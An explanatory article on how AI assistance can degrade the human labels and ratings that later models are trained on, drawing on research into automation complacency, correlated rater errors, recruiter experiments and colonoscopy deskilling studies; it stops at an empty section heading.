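# How AI assistance can degrade the human feedback that AI learns from

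## How a model comes to learn from the people it assists

Many AI systems learn from human judgement. Radiologists mark tumours on scans, moderators decide which posts break the rules, and paid raters choose the better of two chatbot answers. Developers then train a model on these decisions. Once the model works well enough, the same people often start working with it. Radiologists now see scans with a region outlined, and moderators see posts with a suggested verdict. Developers train the next version on the decisions people make with this help. If those people check less, lose the ability to do the task alone or adopt the model's answers as their own, some of the model's mistakes end up in the next version's training data.

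### The loop in four steps

*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) illustrates the loop with a healthcare company that wants to predict diagnoses from patient visits.

1. Doctors see patients and record a diagnosis for each visit.
2. The company trains a model to predict the recorded diagnosis from the symptoms.
3. The model goes into the clinics, where doctors read its prediction before they settle on a diagnosis.
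4. The company collects the new diagnoses and fits the next version of the model to them. This step is retraining, and it leads back to step 3.

A diagnosis from step 3 is an assisted label, meaning a label, rating or decision from a person who first saw a model's output on the question. The diagnoses in step 1 are unassisted. Either kind can differ from the ground truth, which is the correct answer. Establishing what a patient really had can take several specialists, so the company trains on all the diagnoses it has, including the incorrect ones.

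The company also grades the model by how often it matches the doctors, which makes the problem hard to see. Suppose the model misses a rare condition, and doctors who read its predictions begin to miss it too. The model now matches the doctors more often, so its measured accuracy rises. Sühr and colleagues point out that a company in this position cannot tell steady improvement from a downward spiral unless it pays to find out the truth.

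Other feedback loops look similar but work differently. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts feedback loops by the part of the process that a decision alters. A bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, so its decisions select its future data. If the bank charges a risky-looking borrower more interest, it makes default more likely, so its decision changes the event itself. In the clinic, what appears on the doctor's screen changes the record of the patient's disease but not the disease itself. Theorists use the term performative prediction for cases where deploying a model changes the data that developers later train or judge it on.

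To study the whole feedback loop, researchers need to know what the system recommended in each round, how people reacted, and how the developer retrained the system on those reactions. Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Coevolution*, reviewed research on recommender systems and found only a handful of studies that analysed the loop. Those studies typically had data on users' choices, but not on the recommendations that preceded them or how often the platform retrained its system. Large technology companies hold most of the data and rarely publish it, so most evidence covers only one or two steps of the loop at a time.

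### What people supply

The human signal takes several forms, and a model's output can get into each of them by a different route.

| Signal | Everyday example | How a model's output can get in |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A support agent writes an exemplary reply to a complaint | The agent pastes in a chatbot's draft |
| Label | A moderator marks a post as spam | The post arrives with a "probably spam" tag |
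| Correction | A translator fixes a machine-translated sentence | Whatever the translator leaves alone stays as the model wrote it |
| Preference rating | A rater picks the better of two chatbot answers | Another model's critique sits beside the answers |
| Click | A shopper opens the third item in a list of recommendations | The model chose the items and their order |
| Approval | A programmer accepts a suggested line of code | The programmer accepts it without reading closely |

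AI assistance tends to turn demonstrations into corrections. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a demonstration as feedback that does not depend on anything the system did, and a correction as an improvement on an imperfect attempt by the system. For example, a support agent who used to write replies now edits drafts. If the agent leaves a sentence in a draft unchanged, they may have judged it good or may never have read it.

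In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) surveyed 141 papers to build a taxonomy of such signals. Their formal description includes the human's state, such as what the person knows and how tired they are when they respond. They note that current methods often fail to model that context properly. When that happens, the training data doesn't distinguish a tired rater's click from a careful rater's.

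Developers train most chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses preference ratings. They start with a language model that can already follow instructions, generate two or more answers to the same request, and ask raters which is better. They then train a second model, the reward model, on those choices so that it gives higher scores to the sort of answer that raters preferred. Finally, the language model generates many new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model toward higher scores. People never read most of these answers. The reward model scores them in place of the raters, so if the raters share a mistaken preference, it can reward the same mistake on requests they never saw.

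Developers ask people to compare answers because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than composing a good one, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The winning answer only has to be better than the alternative, and sometimes both are wrong. Lambert adds that preference data are thought to work best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one, which is one reason developers collect the data in rounds (Meta's Llama 2 went through 14). Raters in later rounds therefore judge a model that earlier raters helped to shape.

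That alone does not make their ratings assisted, since the answers are what they have to judge. The ratings become assisted when a rater also has a model's help in judging, such as a critique, a suggested score or a chatbot in another window. Even without such help, raters favour long answers, flattery and certain openings, and Lambert warns that the finished model can easily pick up these preferences. Assisted feedback should therefore be compared with ordinary human feedback, including these biases.

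### Complacency, deskilling and deference

Automation complacency is checking an automated system less often or less carefully than the task requires, because it usually works. A moderator who has confirmed two hundred correct spam tags in a row may barely glance at the next one, leaving an error in the data that a closer look would have caught. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, affects experts as well as beginners, and does not go away with simple practice.

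Deskilling means that after a period of doing a task with assistance, a person can no longer do it as well unaided. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, distinguish it from upskilling inhibition, where trainees never acquire the skill because the system handles the cases they would have learned on. In both cases, the unaided judgement behind the data gets worse. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a further possibility, mis-skilling, in which a clinician learns the system's errors as if they were correct and could then repeat them even when working without it. These effects are not inevitable, and Natali and colleagues stress that AI can also serve as a training tool. They add that systematic evidence on who loses skill, and when, is lacking, though tests in colonoscopy have begun to supply some.

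Deference means giving the system's answer as one's own, which puts copied answers into the data. The deference rate counts only cases where the system is wrong, because a person who agrees with a correct answer might have reached it alone. A person can also match a wrong answer by coincidence, so a careful study also needs people who worked without the system. In the extreme case, an annotator hands the whole job to a chatbot. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) lists this practice among the sources of feedback loops in AI training.

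In psychology, anchoring is the pull of a judgement toward a value seen beforehand. For example, a rater who would have given an essay 5 out of 10 might give it 7 after seeing the model's 8, so the model's score can change the label even when the rater doesn't copy it. A related term, automation bias, means following an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. It overlaps with complacency, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* attributes both largely to where people direct their attention. The review also concludes that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, and that it can affect teams as well as individuals.

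It is useful to distinguish these changes partly because they respond differently to the obvious remedy, which is to hide the model's output on some items and collect unassisted labels there. Hiding the output removes the answer that people were copying or drifting toward and forces them to look for themselves, but it doesn't restore a skill they have lost. A developer who compares assisted labels with unassisted ones from the same deskilled staff could find close agreement and be wrongly reassured.

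### Why shared errors do more harm than independent ones

Because individual raters make mistakes, developers often collect several labels per item and keep the majority answer. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) gives two conditions for this to work: each person must be right more often than chance, and their errors must not be highly correlated. AI assistance can make individual raters more accurate while also making their errors highly correlated.

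Take five raters who answer yes-or-no questions, each wrong on 20% of items, independently of the others. The majority is wrong when three or more of them are wrong:

- exactly three wrong: 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² = 0.0512
- exactly four wrong: 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.0064
- all five wrong: 0.2⁵ = 0.0003

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to pick which raters are wrong. The sum is 0.0579, so the majority is wrong on about 5.8% of items, and voting has removed more than two thirds of the error.

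Now suppose all five raters use the same assistant, which is wrong on 10% of items. Each rater adopts its answer 80% of the time and otherwise judges alone as before, with a 20% error rate. When the assistant is wrong, a rater errs either by adopting its answer or by judging alone and getting it wrong, so the error rate is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84. When the assistant is right, a rater errs only by judging alone and getting it wrong, so the error rate is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Each rater's error rate across all items therefore falls from 20% to 12% (0.1 × 0.84 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.12).

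The majority has not improved. Replacing 0.2 with 0.84 in the three lines above gives a majority error of 0.968 on the items where the assistant is wrong. Using 0.04 instead gives 0.0006 on the rest. The total is 0.1 × 0.968 + 0.9 × 0.0006 = 0.097, or about 9.7%, and more than 99% of those errors are on items where the assistant was wrong. These are shared errors, which several people make on the same item because they all saw the same wrong suggestion.

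| | No assistant | Shared assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Error of each rater | 20% | 12% |
| Error of a majority of five | 5.8% | 9.7% |
| Error of a majority of fifteen | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| Two raters agree | 68% | 90% |
| All five wrong together | 0.03% | 4.2% |

Hiring more raters normally improves accuracy, but not when they all use the same assistant. With fifteen such raters, the majority is wrong almost exactly as often as the assistant. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, derive the same kind of floor for committees of AI agents. When members share errors, majority voting leaves some error that adding members can't remove. Keeping the raters apart doesn't help either, because they can share errors without talking to each other. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), on crowds of forecasters, describes AI assistance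 as a new form of social influence in which many people privately consult a single authoritative source.

Agreement between raters, a common check on label quality, rises from 68% to 90% even as the majority labels get worse. A manager relying on that figure would conclude that the assistant was a success.

If a new model were then trained on the assisted majority labels and reproduced them perfectly, it would be wrong on 9.7% of items, hardly better than the 10% of the model it replaces. With unassisted labels from the same five people, it would have been wrong on 5.8%. Scattered errors also tend to cancel out when a model learns from many examples, but a model can learn errors that cluster on one type of item as if they were a rule.

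### Assistance can also improve the labels

Modest changes to the example's numbers reverse its result. With everything else fixed, an assistant that is wrong on fewer than about 5.9% of items makes even the majority vote of five raters more accurate. One that is wrong on between 5.9% and 20% makes each rater more accurate but the majority less accurate. How often raters defer matters just as much. If they still adopt correct suggestions 80% of the time but wrong ones only 40% of the time, the assisted majority is wrong on 5.4% of items, slightly less than with no assistant. Whether people can tell bad suggestions from good ones has to be measured.

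*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews medical studies in which AI assistance improved people's accuracy and others in which it reduced it. In a Swedish randomized trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women, readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, with 44% less reading work. A developer who trained on the assisted readings would have had more of the cancers marked. But in smaller or non-randomized studies, readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong or the AI missed a cancer. People can also rely on AI too little. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on a set of written cases, while physicians scored 76% with access to it and 74% without, a difference well within chance.

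Those studies measured how accurate people were with AI. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, also measured whether people made the same mistakes as one another, which determines how much a majority vote improves accuracy. They ran two field experiments at a Chinese teaching hospital, where 576 medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. Novices who had AI assistance during training became more accurate, both with the AI and without it. But they shared more errors than novices who had the AI only while carrying out the task, so combining their judgements improved accuracy less. In the second experiment, novices first made diagnoses with the AI and then continued without it. Their unaided accuracy improved, and they shared fewer errors.

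## Cockpit automation and the experiments on complacency

Much of the early evidence on complacency comes from pilots and plant operators, who were supervising fallible machines decades before radiologists were. The automation in these studies did not learn from its operators, so the research covers only the step from the system's output to the person's decision, and not retraining. But it does include controlled experiments in which the researchers knew exactly when the machine was wrong.

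### The hard cases are left over

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge starts with designers who regard the human operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. These designers leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, plus the job of monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

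Taking over from an automatic controller requires skill. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while a novice overshoots and the output swings back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argued that this skill fades without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching an automatic controller may handle the plant like a novice. Operators also take over mostly when something has gone wrong, when the job takes more skill than usual.

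Knowledge also depends on practice, because people recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing right now. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out, but an operator who has to respond quickly to a failure doesn't have that time. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

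Bainbridge also cited studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to tell which of its decisions to accept. An annotator who checks a strong model's labels has much the same problem.

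Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practice on a simulator where that was impractical. Her "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to intervene, may need the most spending on operator training.

### Missed failures and wrong instructions

Ten years later, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested the monitoring problem directly. Forty people flew a computer flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the researchers measured how many of those the participants caught.

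For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. Participants with constant reliability became complacent when they also had other tasks to do. After about 20 minutes, they were detecting a substantially smaller share of the failures than participants whose automation fluctuated. When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures efficiently under either pattern.

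*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without an automated aid. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, gives the details. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target. They also had to press buttons when their aircraft passed points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could make mistakes, but that the gauges and the map were always right.

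Skitka counted both forms of automation bias: omission errors (missing an event the aid did not report) and commission errors (following a wrong instruction from the aid). On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen.

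In the abstract of the 1999 paper, Skitka and her co-authors write that the unaided participants outperformed the aided ones. That holds for the events where the aid failed, but over all 100 events the aided students did better. Subtracting the reported averages gives the middle row of this table:

| Average correct responses | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
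| 12 events where it was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aided students made about 11 errors each and the unaided students about 16. But more than half of the aided students' errors were on the 12 events where the aid failed, compared with about 1% of the unaided students' errors. If a developer had used these responses as training labels, the aided set would have been more accurate overall but would have contained many of the aid's mistakes.

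Skitka's second experiment tested remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. The researchers told one group that they could check the aid's instructions and another that they must. They warned a third group about both kinds of error and explained how to avoid them. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. Working in pairs made no significant difference, and neither did the order to check or the on-screen reminder. The warned group followed fewer wrong instructions, on average 2.59 out of six compared with 3.84 under ordinary training, but was no better at noticing events that the aid had failed to announce.

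### Why expertise and instructions help so little

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, traces such errors largely to attention. Someone with several tasks has to choose where to look, and can easily skip a gauge that a computer is already monitoring. If the computer then misses a fault, the person misses it too. If it gives a wrong instruction, the person may act before looking at the evidence against it. People can also look at a reading without paying attention to it, as Bainbridge's log-keepers did with the numbers they wrote down.

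This helps explain the review's finding that experts are susceptible too. Expertise helps a pilot interpret a reading only if the pilot takes it in. Ordinary practice may not help, because a skipped check usually has no consequences and people get no feedback on a failure that nobody noticed.

Skitka's results fit the review's conclusion that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, but they don't rule out that training can reduce it. The group she warned still followed 43% of the aid's wrong instructions. On this evidence, developers are unlikely to gain much by telling annotators to check carefully. Explaining the specific errors that people make with an aid might help, though more against wrong suggestions than against problems the model fails to flag.

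### Which flying skills fade

Pilots take longer to recover a lost skill than to resume checking a gauge they have stopped looking at. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) studied how prolonged use of automation affects pilots' ability to fly by hand. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, 16 pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with full automation, by hand with computer guidance, and by hand using only the raw instrument readings.

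Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that the pilots, even those who said they seldom practised, were still good at scanning instruments and controlling the aircraft. But their cognitive skills had weakened, including the ability to keep track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that pilots have to build a mental picture of where they are and keep updating it, which he called "flat-out intellectual work".

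Bainbridge had expected both kinds of skill to decline, but the manual kind mostly held up in these pilots. The study was small and did not test the same pilots before they started using automation, so some of the weakness could have been there from the start. Still, reading a scan or judging an argument is more like keeping track of an aircraft's position than steering it, so the result gives some reason to expect the loss of skill that researchers have since looked for in clinicians.

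### When skipping a check is the right choice

Human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the research on complacency, arguing that someone who rarely checks a machine that rarely fails may be checking as often as they should. Checking takes time away from other work, so every system has an ideal rate of checking, and only people who check less than that are complacent. Even an ideal checker will miss some failures, so missed failures alone don't prove complacency.

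A simple case shows how low the ideal rate of checking can be. Suppose a system is wrong with probability *p*, a check takes time *c* and always reveals an error, and an uncaught error takes time *L* to fix. Checking saves time on average when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. If a moderator needs 20 seconds to check a spam tag and ten minutes to sort out a wrong one later, checking saves time only if the tag has more than a 1 in 30 chance of being wrong. With a filter that is wrong on 2% of posts, the moderator should skip the check unless something about the post looks odd.

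Alberdi et al. (2009) raise a related concern, arguing that the term "over-reliance" can misrepresent why people make errors with computer support and lead organisations to choose remedies, such as more training, that miss some of the causes.

This objection applies most strongly to the 1993 experiment. Its participants had other tasks to do, and those whose automation kept changing had good reason to check it more often than those whose automation was steady. The experiment shows that people with steady automation miss more failures, but not that they checked too little.

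Skitka's results hold up better. The unaided students caught 97% of the events that the aid failed to announce, so it was feasible to catch them while doing the other tasks. If the aided students had sensibly shifted their attention to those other tasks, they should have gained something from it, but they did not follow the target significantly better or find the work easier. They also thought the aid gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, and this underestimate should have made them check more. The strongest evidence comes from the second experiment, where the researchers set the ideal rate of checking themselves by ordering one group to verify every instruction, and that group still followed 55% of the wrong ones.

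The objection also changes when a person's decisions become training data. The moderator's ten minutes make up for the harm of one wrong tag today. But if the developer later trains on that tag, it may contribute to more wrong tags, which will harm other people. A checking rate that is ideal for the moderator can therefore be too low for training the next model.

### What happens as the AI gets better

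*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) models this trade-off mathematically and reports an experiment with recruiters. In the model, a recruiter decides whether a candidate is good, and an AI supplies a score *s* between 0 and 1. The score has density *a·s*^(*a*−1) for good candidates and *a·*(1−*s*)^(*a*−1) for weak ones. It is pure noise at *a* = 1 and becomes more informative as *a* grows. A correct decision is worth 1. The recruiter can follow the AI without effort, or make an effort that subtracts *C* from this value and guarantees a correct decision. The effort is therefore worthwhile only when the AI's chance of being wrong is greater than *C*.

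To see what this implies, suppose that half the candidates are good and *C* is 0.1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a candidate with score *s* is good is

*s*^(*a*−1) / (*s*^(*a*−1) + (1−*s*)^(*a*−1)).

The recruiter follows the AI when this is below 0.1 or above 0.9, and checks otherwise. At *a* = 3, that means checking candidates who score between 1/4 and 3/4. Final decisions are then wrong in (1/4)³, or about 1.6%, of cases. The same calculation for three versions of the AI gives:

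| *a* | AI alone is wrong | Recruiter checks | Final decisions wrong | Share of AI errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 80% | 1.0% | 4% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 41% | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 10% | 0.7% | 21% |

Final decisions are worse with the second AI than with the first because the recruiter checks so much less. Dell'Acqua's main theoretical result is that this can happen. The third AI is good enough to bring the error rate back down, but the last column keeps rising, and in this example it approaches one third as the AI approaches perfection. Each remaining AI error becomes more likely to end up in the record that a developer would use for retraining, even though the recruiter in this model always checks at the ideal rate.

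Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, on mathematical ability alone. He built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the correct answers. He randomly assigned recruiters to a near-perfect AI, an AI that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75%, or no AI. He told them how accurate their AI was and paid a bonus for correct decisions. The first 12 applications were practice with feedback, and the other 32 counted.

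The figures below add his estimated effects to the average for recruiters without AI:

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |

The result that attracted attention, that recruiters did better with the worse AI, rests on fairly weak evidence. On the yes-or-no decisions the gap was one percentage point, well within chance (p = 0.52). The difference was clearer on a ten-point scale that also took account of the recruiters' confidence, but still borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis).

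The evidence for the difference in time is much stronger, although "falling asleep" is a slightly misleading name for it. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, and the number of clicks barely differed between the groups. Recruiters with the weaker AI stood out by spending an extra ten seconds. Dell'Acqua's model doesn't predict this, since in the model people work hardest when the AI is useless.

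Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, asks whether it might be better for the human to be asleep. Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI were right only 74% of the time. They would have done better to copy all its recommendations, but they rejected about a quarter of them. Recruiters with the near-perfect AI also lost accuracy by overruling it, even though Dell'Acqua had told them it was right more than 99% of the time. Experienced recruiters did better than inexperienced ones with the 75% accurate AI and worse with the near-perfect one.

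The recruiters with the better AI therefore relied on it too little overall, but they also scrutinized it less than other recruiters scrutinized the weaker one. If that pattern continues as models improve, people will check obviously unreliable systems most closely and be less careful in checking good systems for their rarer errors. The same could happen when someone approves the actions of an AI agent that has been right a hundred times in a row.

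The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* (2026) makes clear that Dell'Acqua does not recommend using worse AI. The institute suggests signalling uncertainty on borderline cases, or getting people to engage with a case before they see the recommendation. If people recorded a first answer at that point, the developer would also get an unassisted label for every item, but would lose much of the time that the AI was supposed to save.

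## Colonoscopy with AI, and other tests of lost skill

Asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's helps only if they can still do the task alone. Colonoscopy is a good place to test this because clinics already track what their doctors find and know when they introduced detection software. The doctor (the endoscopist) guides a camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining while pulling it back out. The main targets are adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Detection software analyses the camera's video and marks anything that looks like a polyp.

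### A drop at four Polish centres

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that installed such software in late 2021. As part of a trial, the software then ran only on some days. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before installation with 648 done on days without AI in the three months after. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

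Before the AI arrived, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, on days without it, they found one in 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjusting for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, which suggests that most of the missing ones were less dangerous.

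The drop varied between centres. It was 12.1 percentage points at the centre with the highest starting rate (39.7%) and 8.4 at the next highest, but only 3.8 and 0.8 at the other two. Without the centre that had the biggest drop, the rate fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, a difference that could be due to chance (p is about 0.08). Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean may explain part of the pattern, since a centre that had a good three months by chance would probably have slipped back anyway. The same could be true of individual doctors. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, which was not a significant change. Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist who was not involved in the study, told GI & Hepatology News that his own rate might vary by 8% or more by chance in samples this small.

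A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of the AI from that of anything else that changed that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered the detection rate. Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study has no data on withdrawal time, the time the doctor spends pulling the camera back. Without it, we can't check whether the doctors were rushing.

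Even if the AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that such experienced doctors could become less able in three months, and thinks they may just have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated and less focused without it, which would be automation complacency carrying over to days when the AI was off. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when a polyp detector was running. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title, propose that doctors shift their attention from scanning for polyps to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole lining. Whichever explanation is right, the polyps that doctors miss don't get recorded.

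On the days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. That was 2.9 points higher than on AI-free days in the same months, but lower than the 28.4% from before the software arrived, though this second difference was not significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues therefore suspect that randomised trials have overstated the benefit of detection software, because doctors in the control groups may have done worse than they would have without any exposure to AI. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

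### No drop in Japan or Norway

Sánchez found direct evidence on deskilling from medical AI only in the Polish study, but at least two larger studies have tested for it in colonoscopy. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed 53 endoscopists at one Japanese hospital for three years. The hospital installed detection software in half of its examination rooms, and doctors worked both in rooms that had it and in rooms that didn't. The researchers matched 2,356 examinations with AI to 2,356 without it in similar patients. They tracked detection with a cumulative sum, a running total that moves one way when a doctor finds an adenoma and the other way when they don't. A lasting change in performance changes the slope of this total.

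Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations before they had the software ("high detectors") got better at detecting them without it, while the others stayed about the same. Regression to the mean can't easily explain the high detectors' improvement, since it should have lowered their detection rates.

The study has its own weaknesses. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about it, notes that the team included developers of the detection software and that the study left out beginners. The editorial also wrongly says that the Polish drop was concentrated among less experienced endoscopists, when all 19 were veterans.

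Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, accept that detection rates did not fall, but point out that doctors working without AI found more large adenomas and about twice as many invasive cancers. Henry and East suggest that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. If so, examinations with AI would give a developer plenty of small polyps to train on but too few dangerous ones.

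In their *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team answer that the numbers were small (31 cancers without AI and 16 with it) and that a cancer averaging 2 cm across is hard to miss with or without software. They think the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the matching did not capture. With 2,356 patients in each group, those counts give a p-value of about 0.03, which is much weaker evidence than the 0.001 quoted in both letters. But if the unmatched differences meant that sicker patients were in the rooms without AI, those patients could also have helped keep up the detection rate there, which is the study's main reassuring result.

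*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, for a total of 5,013 examinations. The researchers counted examinations with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, rather than adenomas. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

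Experienced doctors had a rate of 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after the researchers took it away, an odds ratio of 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). That interval rules out a loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but it overlaps with the Polish interval, so a smaller loss would fit both studies. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI. After adjustment, their final rate was about the same as at the start, but three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so this result is less certain. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a separate study of six endoscopists, found that those who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies.

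| | Budzyń and colleagues | Okumura and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 53, no beginners | 13, of whom 7 less experienced |
| Examinations analysed | 1,443, all without AI | 4,712, half with AI | 5,013 in three phases |
| When the AI was on | Some days | Half of the rooms | The middle phase |
| Length | 3 months before, 3 months after | 3 years | About 100 or more examinations per doctor planned in each phase |
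| Detection without AI | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Did not decline | No significant change |

Together, these studies make a large and lasting loss of skill among experienced endoscopists look unlikely. A short-lived dip is still possible. The Polish study covered only the first few months, and a dip of a few weeks could go unnoticed in three years of Japanese data or in the average for a whole phase of the Norwegian study.

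None of the three had a comparison group of doctors who never used the AI. To settle the question, researchers would need to randomly assign doctors or whole clinics to work with or without it for several months, then have everyone work without it. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for one period with AI and one without. But doctors who start with AI may carry any loss into their AI-free period, so two separate groups would give a cleaner answer. Detecting a drop as large as the Polish one would take roughly 820 unaided examinations per group, and more after allowing for differences between doctors. The researchers should also record withdrawal times and test everyone again a few weeks later, since a habit might recover without retraining. Independent experts could review the videos and count the visible polyps each doctor missed, so the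 result would depend less on which patients turned up.

### How a missed polyp becomes "normal tissue"

To train a detector, developers typically collect colonoscopy videos and have annotators outline the polyps in individual frames. Frames without an outline serve as examples of normal tissue, and training penalises the detector for marking anything in them. If a frame shows a polyp that nobody noticed, the detector learns to ignore that polyp and others like it.

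Laboratory tests can correct false alarms in the data but not missed polyps, because a pathologist examines only the suspicious tissue that a doctor removes.

Suppose that 400 out of 1,000 patients have an adenoma, and that a developer labels every examination where the doctor found none as normal. At the Polish centres' original detection rate of 28.4%, the developer would have 716 "normal" videos, of which 116 (16%) came from patients with an adenoma. At 22.4%, the developer would have 776 "normal" videos, of which 176 (23%) came from patients with an adenoma. The drop in detection would leave the developer with fewer examples of adenomas and more mislabelled patients.

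Only some of those videos would teach the detector something false. As Bhuta explains, a doctor misses a polyp either by failing to notice it on the screen or by never getting it into view, for example because it sits behind a fold. If the polyp never comes into view, the frames show normal tissue. The label is wrong only when a polyp appears on the video without an outline, and inattention would leave more polyps unmarked in this way.

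If the AI was running when the videos were recorded, automation bias makes the unlabelled polyps more likely to be types that the current detector misses. A new detector trained on those videos would then miss the same types.

Developers can guard against this by paying specialists to go through entire videos frame by frame without seeing the AI's marks. This is expensive, and it doesn't help if the specialists only look at clips where the original doctor reported a polyp.

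The Polish, Japanese and Norwegian studies counted what doctors found but didn't train a detector on the examinations, so they can't show how many missed polyps would reach a training set or how much worse the next detector would be. Researchers have studied retraining more directly in hospital warning systems.

### Programmers who never learned the skill

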